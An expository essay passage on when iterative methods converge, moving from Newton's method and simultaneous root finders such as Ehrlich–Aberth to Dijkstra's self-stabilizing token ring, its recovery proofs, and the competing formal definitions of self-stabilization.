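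McMullen's result still allows a method to reach a root from some starting points. In *On the Convergence of Newton's Method*, Friedman considers polynomials of degree d whose roots lie within distance 1 of the origin. He proves that the share of the disc of radius 2 from which Newton's method reaches a root is at least (1/d)^(cd² log d), where c is an unspecified constant. *A Density Theorem for Purely Iterative Zero Finding Methods* extends this result to a wide class of other rules. Someone who keeps restarting from random points in that disc will therefore find a root eventually, but the guaranteed share is tiny. With c = 1 and degree 10, it is about 10⁻²³⁰. Each random restart is a disturbance from outside the rule that can free a run from a trap.

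### Enough starting points to find every root

Hubbard and colleagues avoid the problem by using many starting points chosen in advance. They prove that for each degree d, a fixed set of at most 1.11 d(log d)² points is enough to find every root of every polynomial of that degree whose roots all lie within distance 1 of the origin. For degree 100, that is about 2,350 points. If all the roots are real, 1.3d points are enough. A user can make any polynomial meet the distance condition by bounding its roots from the coefficients and rescaling.

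The set works because of the shape of the basins far from the roots. The part of a basin that surrounds its root always has a channel running out to infinity, even when the rest of the plane contains traps. Outside the disc that holds the roots, Newton's rule is close to multiplication by (d − 1)/d, so the channels have a regular shape there. Hubbard and colleagues prove that each root has at least one channel wide enough to be hit by closely spaced points on a few circles around the disc. The guarantee covers the set as a whole, but any single point in it may still end up in a trap or at a root that another point has already found.

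Starting on the circles is safe but slow. For degree 100, each step at first reduces the distance from the centre by only about 1%, and the guarantee requires following thousands of starting points. Later work reduced that number. *A small probabilistic universal set of starting points for finding roots* (2010) gives a random set whose size grows only like d(log log d)² and which finds all the roots with probability as close to 1 as desired. In the experiments reported in *Newton's method in practice II* (2017), 4d equally spaced points on one circle were often enough and 8d always were, but this has not been proved for every polynomial. *On the Efficient Global Dynamics of Newton's Method for Complex Polynomials* (2011) describes experiments that found all the roots of some polynomials with degrees above 100 million.

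### Following all the roots at once

A program can keep d estimates, one for each root, and update them together instead of running Newton's method many times. McMullen's theorem does not apply to such methods, because their state is a list of d complex numbers rather than one. The Weierstrass method, published in 1891, updates each estimate as if the others were already correct. It divides the polynomial's value at that estimate by the product of the estimate's differences from the others, then subtracts the result from the estimate. The Ehrlich–Aberth method runs d copies of Newton's method in parallel, with a correction that pushes each estimate away from the others so that two of them don't settle on the same root.

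*The Weierstrass root finder is not generally convergent* (2020) showed that the Weierstrass method can fail on open sets of starting lists from degree 3 upwards. Both methods work so reliably that numerical analysts had come to regard them as always converging, apart from obvious cases of symmetry. For instance, if a polynomial has real coefficients but some roots that are not real, a list of real starting points stays real and cannot reach those roots. Moving the points slightly into the complex plane usually fixes this.

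The Ehrlich–Aberth method was considered reliable for longer. Grabbel, Srkalovic and Schleicher (2026), in *The Ehrlich-Aberth root finder is not generally convergent*, found a polynomial of degree 7 for which seven estimates fall into a repeating cycle of four steps. After two steps, five of the estimates return to their places while the other two swap places, and those two return after four. Near the cycle, each complete circuit multiplies the remaining deviation by about 0.735 in the long run, so the cycle is attracting. The team, which wrote most of its search code with Anthropic's Claude, confirmed the cycle with interval arithmetic, which keeps rigorous bounds on rounding errors. A short argument extends the result to every higher degree.

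The trap is between 10⁻⁶ and 2 × 10⁻⁵ wide, depending on the direction. Grabbel and colleagues estimate that a random polynomial and a random list of starts, drawn from a suitably placed unit cube, would hit it with probability below 10⁻¹²⁷. They call these figures very rough and say that a unit cube has no special significance. Their result covers the version of the method that updates all the estimates simultaneously, while MPSolve, a widely used program, updates them one after another. They found no attracting cycles below degree 7 but don't claim that none exist.

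The Ehrlich–Aberth trap matters as much for general convergence as the cubic's trap at 0 and 1, because both are open sets of starting points from which the iteration fails. It matters far less for robustness, because a disturbance of one part in ten thousand would move the estimates out of it, whereas the cubic's trap extends about a tenth of a unit on each side of 0.

### Higher-order methods

Newton's method uses a function's value and slope. Higher-order methods use more derivatives to fit the curve more closely, and researchers have recently asked whether they also have larger basins. *Higher-Order Root-Finding Algorithm and its Applications* (2025) compares basins for z⁶ − z + 1 across several orders, and predicts fractal behaviour with six large regions, one for each root. Its sixth-order method has the same basins as the sixth-order method in Householder's older family. Householder's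 formulas for a polynomial use only the four arithmetic operations on the estimate and the coefficients, so McMullen's theorem applies to them too. Extra derivatives can speed up the last few steps, but they can't make such a method generally convergent for polynomials of degree 4 and above.

The gains are clearer in minimization, where Newton's method looks for points of zero slope, which can also be maxima or saddle points. In *Higher-Order Newton Methods with Polynomial Work per Iteration*, Ahmadi, Chaudhry and Zhang (2023) replace the function near the estimate with a polynomial that uses more derivatives than Newton's method does, add just enough of a penalty to make the polynomial bowl-shaped, and move to its lowest point. One of their examples is √(x² + 1) − 1, a smooth bowl with its minimum at 0. The ordinary Newton step takes x to −x³. It converges from starts between −1 and 1, alternates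 between 1 and −1 from a start at 1, and diverges from a start at 1.5, going to −3.4 and then 38. The new method reaches the minimum from up to about 3.4 away with three derivatives, 4.5 with four and 5.9 with five.

In another of their examples, if the ordinary method starts more than about 1.712 from the minimum, it ends up alternating between 13.494 and −13.494, even though the function is strongly convex (it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount). The third-order method converges from every start.

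Using more derivatives can remove some starting points from the basin. On the Beale function, a standard test problem with two variables, the third-order method has a larger and less broken-up basin than the ordinary method, whose basin is fractal, but each basin contains starting points that the other lacks. Ahmadi and colleagues prove convergence from every starting point only for a modified method that uses an odd number of derivatives. Their proof also requires a function that curves upwards in every direction at every point, has bounded level sets (the regions below any given height), and has a known limit on how fast the highest derivative used can change.

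Each step also takes more computation, because the computer must solve two optimization problems to build the polynomial and find its minimum. Quanta Magazine's *Three Hundred Years Later, a Tool from Isaac Newton Gets an Update* reported in 2025 that gradient descent therefore remained the better choice for applications such as machine learning. Ahmadi told the magazine that he hoped the method would be faster in practice within 10 to 20 years.

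## How does Dijkstra's ring of machines recover from any corrupted state?

Dijkstra studied systems in which no part can read the whole state, unlike a root-finding program, which can do so at every step. In these systems, several processes run at their own speeds and share something that only one of them may use at a time, such as a printer. If they had a common memory that recorded the state of the whole system, each process could check it before acting, and wait if acting would break the rule. Dijkstra asked how to enforce the rule without a common memory, when each process can read only its own state and the states of a few neighbours. People had designed such systems before, but in all the designs he knew, a system that got into a wrong state could stay wrong forever, and usually did.

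Dijkstra modelled each process as a machine with a finite number of states. A machine has a privilege when its own state and its neighbours' states meet a condition that allows it to move, meaning to change its state. Several machines may have privileges at once, so an imaginary scheduler, which he called the central daemon, picks one privilege at a time, and the machine that has it moves before the next pick. Because the machines' relative speeds are unknown, the daemon may pick in any order, and a proof that the system recovers has to cover the worst possible sequence of picks.

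The designer decides which states of the whole system are legitimate, but Dijkstra put four conditions on the choice:

1. Every legitimate state has at least one privilege.
2. Every possible move from a legitimate state leads to a legitimate state.
3. Every privilege is present in at least one legitimate state.
4. Some sequence of moves leads from any legitimate state to any other.

Without the third condition, one machine could work forever while the others never got a turn.

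Dijkstra wrote that, as far as he knew, the existence of non-trivial self-stabilizing systems had been an open question for more than a year. In his first write-up, *Self-stabilization in spite of distributed control* (1973), he recalls alternating for months between looking for a solution and trying to prove that there was none. The idea for the daemon came from relaxation, an iterative calculation that repeatedly adjusts each number to fit its neighbours. In the case he had studied, the numbers settled when he adjusted them one at a time in random order, but could oscillate when he adjusted them all at once.

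### The rule and one run

The simplest of Dijkstra's three solutions uses N + 1 machines in a ring, numbered from 0 to N. Each machine holds a whole number from 0 to K − 1. The left neighbour of machine 0 is machine N.

- Machine 0 has a privilege when its number equals its left neighbour's. Its move is to add 1, with K − 1 going back to 0.
- Every other machine has a privilege when its number differs from its left neighbour's. Its move is to copy that neighbour.

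The aim is a state with exactly one privilege, which then serves as permission to use the printer. Later writers often call the privilege a token.

Suppose there are four machines, K is 4, and a fault has left the numbers at (2, 0, 3, 2). All four machines then have a privilege. The table shows one possible series of picks by the daemon.

| Machine that moves | State afterwards | Machines with a privilege |
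|---|---|---|
| (start) | (2, 0, 3, 2) | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | (2, 0, 3, 3) | 1, 2 |
| 2 | (2, 0, 0, 3) | 1, 3 |
| 1 | (2, 2, 0, 3) | 2, 3 |
| 3 | (2, 2, 0, 0) | 2 |
| 2 | (2, 2, 2, 0) | 3 |
| 3 | (2, 2, 2, 2) | 0 |

From here only one machine can move at a time, so the daemon has no choice about which moves next. Machine 0 changes its state to 3, machines 1, 2 and 3 copy the 3 in turn, machine 0 changes to 0, and so on. The privilege circulates for as long as the machines run.

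The rule that passes the privilege around the ring in normal running also removes extra privileges. No machine detects the fault or switches to a repair procedure. For example, the ring has two privileges in state (2, 2, 0, 3) and one in (2, 2, 0, 0). In both states, machine 2 holds 0 and its left neighbour holds 2, so machine 2 can't distinguish the states and copies the 2 either way.

If the daemon instead picks machines 0, 3 and 0 from the same start, the states are (3, 0, 3, 2), (3, 0, 3, 3) and (0, 0, 3, 3). The last state has only one privilege, at machine 2, so the ring recovers in three moves instead of four.

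### Why every run recovers

A large ring has too many possible runs to check one by one, but a short argument covers them all. The version here follows *A Note on K-State Self-Stabilization in a Ring with K = N* (Fokkink, Hoepman and Pang, 2005) and first assumes that K is greater than N.

At least one machine can always move. If none of machines 1 to N has a privilege, each of them holds the same number as its left neighbour, so all the numbers in the ring are equal. Machine 0 then holds the same number as machine N, so it has a privilege and can move.

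The other machines can't keep moving forever without machine 0. To see this, give each privileged machine i other than machine 0 a weight of N + 1 − i, and add up the weights. When machine i moves, it loses its privilege. The only privilege it can create is at machine i + 1, which weighs 1 less, so the total falls by at least 1. When machine N moves, it can only give a privilege to machine 0, which has no weight. In the run above the total goes 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. It starts at no more than N(N + 1)/2, and once it reaches 0, machine 0 is the only machine the daemon can pick. (Fokkink and colleagues use the weight N − i. That gives machine N a weight of 0, so its moves would leave the total unchanged, and the extra 1 is needed.)

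Machines 1 to N hold at most N different numbers. There are K possible numbers and K is greater than N, so at least one number, say v, is missing from these machines. They only copy, so none of them can hold v until machine 0 does. Machine 0 keeps getting its turn and goes up by 1 each time, so it reaches v after at most K − 1 moves.

Machine 0 then can't change its value until machine N also holds v. Machine N can get v only from machine N − 1, which can get it only from machine N − 2, and so on back to machine 0. A machine that has copied v keeps it, because its left neighbour isn't changing. So by the time v reaches machine N, every machine in the ring holds it. Only machine 0 is then privileged, and from that point on exactly one machine is always privileged.

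In the run shown in the table, the missing number was 1, and the ring recovered before machine 0 had moved. The proof gives a point by which the ring must have recovered, but many runs recover earlier.

Dijkstra had proved the result differently in 1973. He coloured blue every number that machine 0 creates, starting with its first move, and every copy of those numbers. All other numbers were white. If the values are renumbered so that the first blue number is 0, the next blue numbers are 1, 2, 3 and so on. White numbers at machine N can trigger at most N moves of machine 0, including the first, and those moves create the numbers 0 to N − 1. For machine 0 to move again from N − 1, machine N must hold a blue N − 1. Blue numbers never increase going round the ring from machine 0, because the older ones have travelled further, so if machines 0 and N both hold a blue N − 1, every machine between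 them does too.

### How many values does each machine need?

Dijkstra's colouring needs only K ≥ N, but when K = N the missing-number argument needs one more step, because the N ordinary machines could hold all N numbers. Hoepman (1999) supplied that step in *Self-stabilizing mutual exclusion on a ring, even if K = N*. Suppose machine 0 moves from b to b + 1 and later moves again. Machine N held b at the first move and must hold b + 1 at the second, so in between it copied b + 1 from machine N − 1. Just after that copy, both machines hold b + 1, so the N ordinary machines hold at most N − 1 different numbers. At least one of the K numbers is therefore missing, and the rest of the proof applies. The argument requires N > 1, since otherwise machine N − 1 is machine 0.

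Hoepman presented this as a correction to common belief. Fokkink and colleagues later pointed out that the 1974 paper already contained the result. The heading of the solution gives the condition K > N, but Dijkstra adds in a note that K ≥ N is enough with a central daemon. Fokkink and colleagues also checked the proof with PVS, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument.

With fewer values, the ring may never recover. Ghosh (1990), in *Understanding Self-Stabilization in Distributed Systems Part I*, gave a failing case with four machines and K = 2. Starting from (1, 1, 0, 1), if the daemon picks machines 0, 3, 2 and 1 in that order, the ring reaches (0, 0, 1, 0), which is the starting state with 0s and 1s swapped. Another four picks in the same order return it to the start, and it has at least three privileges throughout. Dolev and Herman (2001), in *Dijkstra's Self-Stabilizing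 Algorithm in Unsupportive Environments*, gave a similar run for five machines and K = 3. They explain that the run keeps all three numbers in the ring at every step, so machine 0 never has a new one to introduce.

These failures depend on the daemon's choices. From (1, 1, 0, 1), a daemon that picked machine 2 first would return the ring to a legitimate state in one move. Whether this state is in the basin therefore depends on whether we define the basin as the states from which the system can recover or those from which it must. Dijkstra's definition requires the system to recover whatever the daemon chooses. The distinction doesn't arise for a rule like Newton's method, because each state has only one successor.

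Cherif, Devismes and Robert have since used logic solvers to search for such failures. They translate the ring's rule into logical formulas, and the solver checks either for convergence or for a loop that never leaves the illegitimate states.

### 256 states, 40 states, 16 states

The ring in the table has 4⁴ = 256 states. If exactly one machine has a privilege, either all four numbers are equal, which gives 4 states, or the number changes once between machine 0 and machine 3. That change can happen at 3 places, with 4 choices for the first number and 3 for the second, which gives 36 more states. So 40 of the 256 states have exactly one privilege.

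Once the ring has settled, it doesn't visit all of these states. When all the numbers are equal, machine 0 raises its number by 1, so any two different numbers in the ring then differ by exactly 1, as in (3, 2, 2, 2) and (3, 3, 2, 2). The final cycle has 16 states: 4 with all the numbers equal and 12 with two different numbers. The state (2, 2, 0, 0) in the table is one of the 24 that have a single privilege but aren't on the cycle. The ring leaves those 24 within three moves and, unless there is another fault, never returns to them.

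The set of 40 states and the set of 16 both fit the usual picture of a target, because every run from any of the 256 states enters each set and stays in it. The same is true of larger sets, such as the 112 states with at most two privileges. A move removes one privilege and creates at most one, so the number of privileges never rises. As with the halving rule, the tendency to converge doesn't determine which set is the target.

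Only the set of 16 states on the cycle meets all four of Dijkstra's conditions. Every run ends up on this cycle, so any non-empty set that no move can leave must contain all of it. The fourth condition requires a path from every legitimate state to every other. No path leads from the cycle to a state outside it, such as from (2, 2, 2, 2) to (2, 2, 0, 0), so no state outside the cycle can be legitimate.

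Dijkstra wrote that he had chosen "those states in which exactly one privilege is present", which is the set of 40 and breaks his fourth condition. Fokkink and colleagues call the 40 states stable and the 16 on the cycle legitimate. The difference doesn't matter for sharing a printer, since one machine at a time has permission in all 40, but it does matter for measuring how small the target is compared with the basin. A ring of N + 1 machines with K values each has K + NK(K − 1) states with one privilege, of which K(N + 1) are on the cycle. For ten machines with ten values each, that makes 820 and 100 out of ten billion.

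The ring's target is a cycle of states rather than a single value like √2. If a fault changed all four machines from 2 to 0, the ring would move far along its cycle, and the rule would not return it to where it would otherwise have been. The ring resembles the wrapping counter in this way, although it does return to its cycle after any fault in its numbers.

A fault in the program can still stop the ring permanently. If the fault made machine 0 follow the same rule as the others, no machine in a ring at (2, 2, 2, 2) would have a privilege.

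### Why can't the machines all be the same?

According to the 1974 paper, the crucial discovery was that the machines in the ring could not all be identical. Dijkstra had explained why the year before, for rings with a composite (non-prime) number of machines.

Four identical machines in a ring can be in the state (a, b, a, b). Machines 0 and 2 both hold a, and the neighbours of both hold b, so if one has a privilege, the other does too. If the daemon picks machine 0 and then machine 2, both make the same change, because they aren't neighbours and the first move changes nothing that machine 2 can read. The state is now (c, b, c, b), which has the same symmetry. There may be a single privilege between the two moves, but after the second move the privileges come in pairs again. A daemon that keeps picking opposite machines prevents the ring from ever settling on one privilege, even if it picks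 every machine equally often.

The same argument applies to six machines in a state like (a, b, c, a, b, c), and to any composite number of machines. It holds for any rule in which each machine's next state depends only on what it reads. If the machines chose their moves at random, the two moves might differ.

The argument fails when the number of machines is prime. With five machines, a state looks the same after a rotation only if all the numbers are equal. Matching machines are then neighbours, so as soon as one moves, the next one reads a different number.

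Breaking the symmetry isn't enough to guarantee recovery. Ghosh describes seven identical machines with three states each, in which a machine has a privilege unless its number is one more than its left neighbour's. There is always at least one privilege, and two privileges merge when they meet, but a daemon can move them round the ring in step so that they never do. Burns and Pachl showed that a self-stabilizing rule for identical machines exists for every prime ring size. In their basic version, the number of states per machine grows with the square of the ring size n, and a refined version reduces this to the order of n²/ln n. With one exceptional machine, n − 1 states per machine are enough.

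Dijkstra considered making all the machines different, but chose to make only one exceptional. Unlike the ordinary machines, machine 0 can introduce new numbers and keep each one until it has travelled all the way round the ring.

### How long does recovery take?

The daemon decides how long recovery takes, so the useful figure is the largest number of moves it can force. Ghosh estimated that this was at most of the order of Kn² for n machines. PADEC, a library of proofs about self-stabilizing algorithms that the proof assistant Coq has checked, gives the exact figure for rings of four or more machines with K at least n. Before only one privilege is left, there can be at most

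3n(n − 1)/2 − n − 1

moves, however large K is. That is 13 moves for four machines, 38 for six and 14,749 for a hundred.

The library also constructs a run that takes this long. For four machines, it starts at (0, 2, 1, 0), where all four have a privilege, and the daemon picks machines 0, 3, 2, 1 in that order three times. The numbers are then (3, 3, 2, 1), which still has two privileges, and the thirteenth move removes one of them. This order is slow because machine 3 copies its neighbour just before that neighbour changes, so old numbers move along the ring one place at a time and stay apart for as long as possible.

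During those moves, more than one machine may have permission to use the printer. Dijkstra's algorithm guarantees that this will end, but it doesn't prevent machines from using the printer simultaneously before then.

### Four states and three states

The ring described so far needs more states per machine as it gets longer. The 1974 paper gives two other solutions in which the number stays fixed.

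In the four-state solution, each machine holds one bit x and a flag that is either up or down. Machine 0's flag is always up and machine N's is always down, so those two machines have only two states each.

- Machine 0 flips its bit if the machine on its right has the same bit and a flag that is down.
- Machine N flips its bit if it differs from its left neighbour's.
- A machine in between also flips its bit if it differs from its left neighbour's, and sets its flag to up. In addition, it lowers its flag if that flag is up and its right neighbour has the same bit and a flag that is down.

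In normal operation, a changed bit travels from machine 0 to machine N, and then the flags go down one after another on the way back. When the lowering reaches machine 0, that machine flips its bit again. The privilege moves back and forth along a line instead of around a ring, and machines 0 and N never need to read each other. Four machines of this kind have 64 combined states, 12 of which make up the back-and-forth cycle.

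In the three-state solution, each machine holds 0, 1 or 2, and 2 + 1 counts as 0. A machine between the two ends copies either neighbour if that neighbour is one ahead of it. Machine 0 goes down by 1 if its right neighbour is one ahead of it. If machine N's left neighbour and machine 0 hold the same value, and machine N is not already one ahead of that value, machine N changes to one ahead of it.

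Dijkstra's November 1973 note, *Self-stabilization with three-state machines*, explains why this works by looking at the gaps between the machines. It puts a plus in a gap if the left number is one higher than the right, a minus if it is one lower, and nothing if they are equal. When the machines between the first and last move, pluses travel right and minuses travel left. If a plus and a minus meet, both disappear. Two pluses that meet turn into one minus, and two minuses turn into one plus. Machine 0 turns each minus that arrives into a plus and sends it back.

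Only machine N can add signs. It creates a minus on its left, and absorbs a plus if one is there. Extra signs could stay in the ring forever only if machine N created two minuses for each one that reached machine 0, which is impossible because machine 0 always moves at least once between two moves of machine N. Eventually a single sign is left, bouncing between the two ends. Dijkstra remarked that a three-state machine needs two bits of storage, which is enough for four states, so the result might be "totally insignificant".

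Dijkstra's 1974 paper left out the proofs of all three solutions. He published a proof of the three-state solution in *A belated proof of self-stabilization* (1986). According to Fokkink and colleagues, he acknowledged there that the verification was not trivial.

### Why did few people notice?

The 1974 paper is less than two pages long and mentions that two computers sharing resources were using the first solution within weeks of its discovery. Dijkstra said that the question of whether self-stabilization was useful for starting a system, for making it robust or only as a puzzle was outside the paper's scope. The version he submitted, *Self-stabilizing systems with distributed control*, began with the graph of machines and had no introduction to explain why anyone should want self-stabilization. Both versions borrow a colleague's remark that the appreciation "is left as an exercise for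 the reader".

Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who worked on similar problems, considered the solutions Dijkstra's most brilliant work. In *Dijkstra Book Chapter on Concurrent Algorithms* (2021), Lamport says the paper was neglected because it gave so little motivation. He believes it was the first paper devoted to fault tolerance in concurrent algorithms, although the term does not appear in it, as he noted in a 1983 conference talk. On the page for the published talk, *Solved Problems, Unsolved Problems and NonProblems in Concurrency* (1984), he says that the paper "had disappeared without a trace" by the time of the talk, and he counts bringing it back among his greatest contributions to computer science.

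The talk introduced self-stabilization to the researchers at that conference, the main one for the theory of distributed computing, and it became a regular topic there. In 2002, the year Dijkstra died, the conference gave the 1974 paper its influential-paper award. The award has been named after him since 2003, according to EATCS's *Dijkstra Prize* page.

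## What exactly must a self-stabilizing algorithm guarantee?

Three of Dijkstra's four conditions on legitimate states concern sharing a printer. Later definitions dropped these so that they could cover other tasks. They kept the remaining condition and the promise of recovery:

- **Closure:** every move from a legitimate state leads to a legitimate state.
- **Convergence:** every run, from any state at all, reaches a legitimate state after finitely many moves.

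Tixeuil (2009), in *Self-stabilizing Algorithms*, combines closure and convergence in one definition. A property of states is closed if every run that starts with the property keeps it. One closed property converges to another if every run that starts with the first eventually has the second. A program stabilizes to a property if "true", the property that every state has, converges to it.

Self-stabilization is the extreme case of fault tolerance as Arora and Gouda (1993) defined it in *Closure and convergence*. For a given class of faults, their definition places a larger set of states around the set of legal ones. While the faults keep occurring, the state must stay within the larger set, and once they stop, it must return to the legal set. In self-stabilization the larger set contains every possible state, so no corruption of the data can take the system out of it.

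### How the two definitions differ

A self-stabilizing algorithm must reach a legitimate state from every starting state, so a single state from which it fails refutes the claim. Newton's method for x² = 2 fails this test only at 0, and from every other real number it converges to one of the two roots. Flint's basin of attraction can leave out some states, so we have to find its boundary.

The designer still has to decide which variables make up the state. Each of Dijkstra's three-state machines stores its number in two bits, and a fault in those bits can produce a fourth pattern that the proof doesn't cover. For the guarantee to hold on real hardware, the program needs a rule for that pattern too. *Self-Stabilization and Recovery*, a set of lecture notes from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, raises a similar worry about a bit that, if flipped, would tell a machine to stop running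 the algorithm.

If an algorithm cannot meet the full guarantee, a designer can require convergence from a limited set of starting states, which is closer to Flint's basin. In k-stabilization, the system starts only in states that differ from some legitimate state in the memories of at most k machines. Devismes, Tixeuil and Yamashita (2007), in *Weak vs. Self vs. Probabilistic Stabilization*, note that some tasks have k-stabilizing solutions but no self-stabilizing ones.

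Flint wants the target to be small compared with the basin, but closure and convergence don't limit its size. A program for which every state is legitimate satisfies both, a case Dijkstra dismissed as trivial. Most of Flint's examples also come to rest, like the ball at the bottom of the valley, while a self-stabilizing program may have to keep changing state. Tixeuil separates static problems, such as colouring a network so that no two neighbours share a colour, from dynamic ones, such as passing a token round a ring forever.

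Flint's definition has no separate clause about staying in the target, and the wrapping counter shows why one is useful. From any number between 0 and 1023, adding 1 repeatedly brings the counter to 0 within 1023 steps, and it returns to 0 however often someone overwrites it. So the counter converges to 0 in the sense above. But the set {0} isn't closed, because the counter leaves 0 on the next step. A closure requirement therefore excludes the counter, which we wouldn't ordinarily call a system for reaching 0.

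Current definitions differ on closure. *The R(1)W(1) Communication Model for Self-Stabilizing Distributed Algorithms* (2025) uses the standard pair, convergence and closure. *Introducing the Self-Stabilizing SLEEPING Model* (2026) keeps convergence but replaces closure with correctness, meaning that every run from a legitimate state must behave as specified. This can allow a smaller target. In Dijkstra's ring of four machines with four values, every run eventually cycles through the same 16 states. One of these is (2, 2, 2, 2), and from there exactly one machine has a privilege at all times. The set containing only (2, 2, 2, 2) therefore meets the 2026 definition, even though the ring leaves it at once and takes 16 moves to come back. Under closure, the smallest possible target is all 16 states.

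In *Self-Stabilization Bibliography*, Herman (2002) remarked that self-stabilization had no universally agreed formal definition and expected the number of definitions to keep growing. Some authors define legitimacy by states and others by the history of a run.

### Systems that only keep things as they are

A reader of Flint's essay objected to the rule that the basin must be larger than the target. The reader imagined a highly capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a particular position for as long as possible, and which loses interest once someone disturbs the pieces. Its basin and target are identical, so Flint's definition excludes it along with the bottle cap. The reader thought this needlessly ruled out goals of maintaining a status quo.

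The AI provides closure without convergence, and specifically closure under faults, meaning that it keeps the position intact while other people try to change it. This is harder to achieve than closure under a program's own moves. A rule that leaves every number in a register unchanged has that weaker kind of closure for any set of numbers, but it offers no protection, because if someone overwrites the register, the new value stays.

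Arora and Gouda's definition covers this as the case in which the larger set and the legal set are the same, so a fault of the given class never takes the system out of its legal states. Tixeuil calls a method "masking" if its users never see the effect of a fault. His example is replacing one component with three identical ones and acting on the majority result. He contrasts such methods with self-stabilizing ones, whose users may see erratic behaviour until the system has recovered.

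Whether Flint's definition excludes the AI depends on what the configuration includes. If it includes only the chess pieces, nothing converges, so the AI is excluded. If it also includes people's hands, the AI moves the system from "position intact, hand approaching" to "position intact, hand gone". The target is then smaller than the basin, so the AI qualifies. A chess set glued to its board also survives a passing hand, but it doesn't qualify on either description because the glue doesn't drive the hand away. The reader preferred to replace the target set with a utility function, which scores every state. The AI would then get credit for maintaining a high score, but so would the glue.

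### Why a self-stabilizing program can't finish

Herman's guide ends with questions that people outside the field often ask, but doesn't answer them. One is when a self-stabilizing algorithm terminates. It never does, except in one trivial kind of case, and the lecture notes from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics give a short proof.

Suppose a machine should output A in one situation but B in another, perhaps because the network's shape or the input data is different, and A would be wrong in the second. In the first situation, the program finishes with output A and leaves the machine's memory in some final state. In the second, a fault could put the machine's memory in that same state. The machine would then make no more moves because its program has finished, so it would output A forever and the system would never recover.

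The proof fails if one output is correct in every situation and faults can't change that output. The notes give the example of colouring a network by using each machine's identification number as its colour. Flint's square-root program isn't an exception, even though √2 is always the right answer, because it keeps its answer in ordinary memory, where faults can change it.

The same notes explain how to turn an ordinary program that finishes into a self-stabilizing one that keeps running, a method they credit to Baruch Awerbuch and others in 1991. Suppose the original program is deterministic and finishes after R rounds, in each of which the machines exchange messages with their neighbours. In the new version, each machine stores a state for every round and keeps recomputing all of them. It computes the first from its input, the second from the first-round messages it receives, and so on.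 After the last fault, the first-round states are correct almost immediately, the second-round states are correct one exchange of messages later, and the output is correct after at most R exchanges. Every message has to carry the contents of all R rounds. The input also has to be stored where faults can't change it, because changing the input changes the correct output.

A program that never terminates can still reach a state that it no longer changes. *Introducing the Self-Stabilizing SLEEPING Model* calls an algorithm silent if its legitimate states are exactly the terminal ones, in which no machine has a move. In colouring, for example, suppose each machine has at least one more colour available than it has neighbours, and the daemon picks one machine at a time. A machine that shares a colour with a neighbour changes to a colour that none of its neighbours has. Once no neighbours share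 a colour, the machines stop changing, but each keeps comparing its colour with its neighbours' colours and can change again after a new fault.

In this example, each machine moves at most once, because after its move it clashes with no neighbour and no neighbour later picks its colour. *Efficient Heuristics and Machine Learning Approach for Fault Characterization* (2026) uses the term monotonic stabilization for programs in which each machine changes its output at most once during recovery. Dijkstra's ring cannot be silent, because its task is to keep the token moving, and it cannot be monotonic, because a machine may have to copy several wrong numbers before it gets a right one.

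Because any memory can be corrupt, no machine can be certain that recovery is over. A machine could record that the system is in a legitimate state, but a fault could have written the same record. Tixeuil points out that this rules out self-stabilizing solutions for tasks where an error must never happen. According to Herman, researchers have shown that an outside observer with undamaged memory can establish that a ring is in a legitimate state sooner than the worst-case recovery time.

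"Stabilizing" also has a weaker meaning. In *Content-Oblivious Leader Election in 2-Edge-Connected Networks* (2025), an algorithm is stabilizing if every machine's output eventually stops changing, and terminating if every machine eventually declares that it has finished. A stabilizing algorithm in this sense need not work from arbitrary starting states, so it may not recover from corrupted memory.

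### Four meanings of "tendency"

Flint doesn't say how reliably a system must move towards its target. Researchers in self-stabilization have had to specify this, because in their systems several runs can start from the same state.

Devismes and colleagues describe a case with just two machines. They are neighbours at the centre of a network and must elect one of themselves leader. Each holds a bit, and the leader is the one whose bit is 1 when the other's is 0. If the bits are equal, each machine may flip its own. The outcome depends on who moves when:

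| Who moves when the bits are equal | What happens | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| One machine, in any order | The first move elects a leader | Every run recovers |
| Both machines, every time | The bits go from 0, 0 to 1, 1 and back forever | No run recovers |
| One or both, at the daemon's choice | Some runs recover and others never do | Recovery is possible |
| One or both, at random | With the three options equally likely, two steps in three elect a leader | Recovery has probability 1 |

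Only the first row is self-stabilization in the strict sense. The third is weak stabilization, which requires only that from every state at least one run reaches a legitimate state. The fourth is probabilistic stabilization. No rule can provide the strict guarantee if the machines are identical and the daemon may move both at once. If both start in the same state and always move together, they stay in the same state, so there is never a leader.

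Some guarantees hold only for fair schedules, which places them between guarantees for every run and guarantees for some runs. If one machine runs the halving rule and another runs the wrapping counter, an unfair daemon can always pick the counter, so that the first machine's number never reaches 0. Under weak fairness, a machine that stays continuously able to move must eventually get a turn, which is enough for the number to reach 0. Strong fairness also guarantees a turn to a machine that repeatedly becomes able to move but does not stay able. Dijkstra's ring stabilizes without either assumption.

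Requiring the daemon to be fair does not help the two machines elect a leader, because moving both of them every time is fair. Fairness does not always help when only one machine moves at a time, either. Devismes and colleagues consider a ring of six identical machines with four states each, which follow the same rule as Ghosh's seven. If two tokens start on opposite sides of the ring and the daemon moves them alternately, every machine gets its turn but the tokens never meet.

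### From "possible" to "almost certain"

If the daemon in that ring picks one of the two tokens at random each time, the gap between them is equally likely to grow or shrink by 1. Two tokens on opposite sides of the ring then meet after nine moves on average. More generally, Devismes and colleagues proved that a deterministic algorithm with finitely many states recovers with probability 1 under a random scheduler if and only if recovery is possible from every state.

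If a system has finitely many states and each has some path to a legitimate state, a random scheduler reaches a legitimate state with probability 1. From any state, the scheduler has a nonzero chance of following such a path. If it strays, it ends up in another state that also has a path. Because there are finitely many states, the smallest of these chances is also above zero, so the probability that every attempt fails shrinks towards zero.

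In Dijkstra's ring, the theorem covers the failures caused by giving the machines too few values. With four machines and two values, a hostile daemon can prevent recovery forever. But recovery is possible from every state, because picking machines 1, 2 and 3 in order, skipping any that already agree with their left neighbour, makes all four values equal. A daemon that picks at random among the privileged machines makes these picks with probability at least 1 in 64, so after 3,000 moves the chance that the ring has not recovered is less than one in six million.

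The theorem requires a finite number of states. For example, suppose a counter with no upper limit stops at 0 and otherwise goes up by 1 with probability 2/3 or down by 1 with probability 1/3. Recovery is always possible, because a run of downward steps leads from any number to 0. But a counter that starts at 1 has only a 1/2 probability of ever reaching 0.

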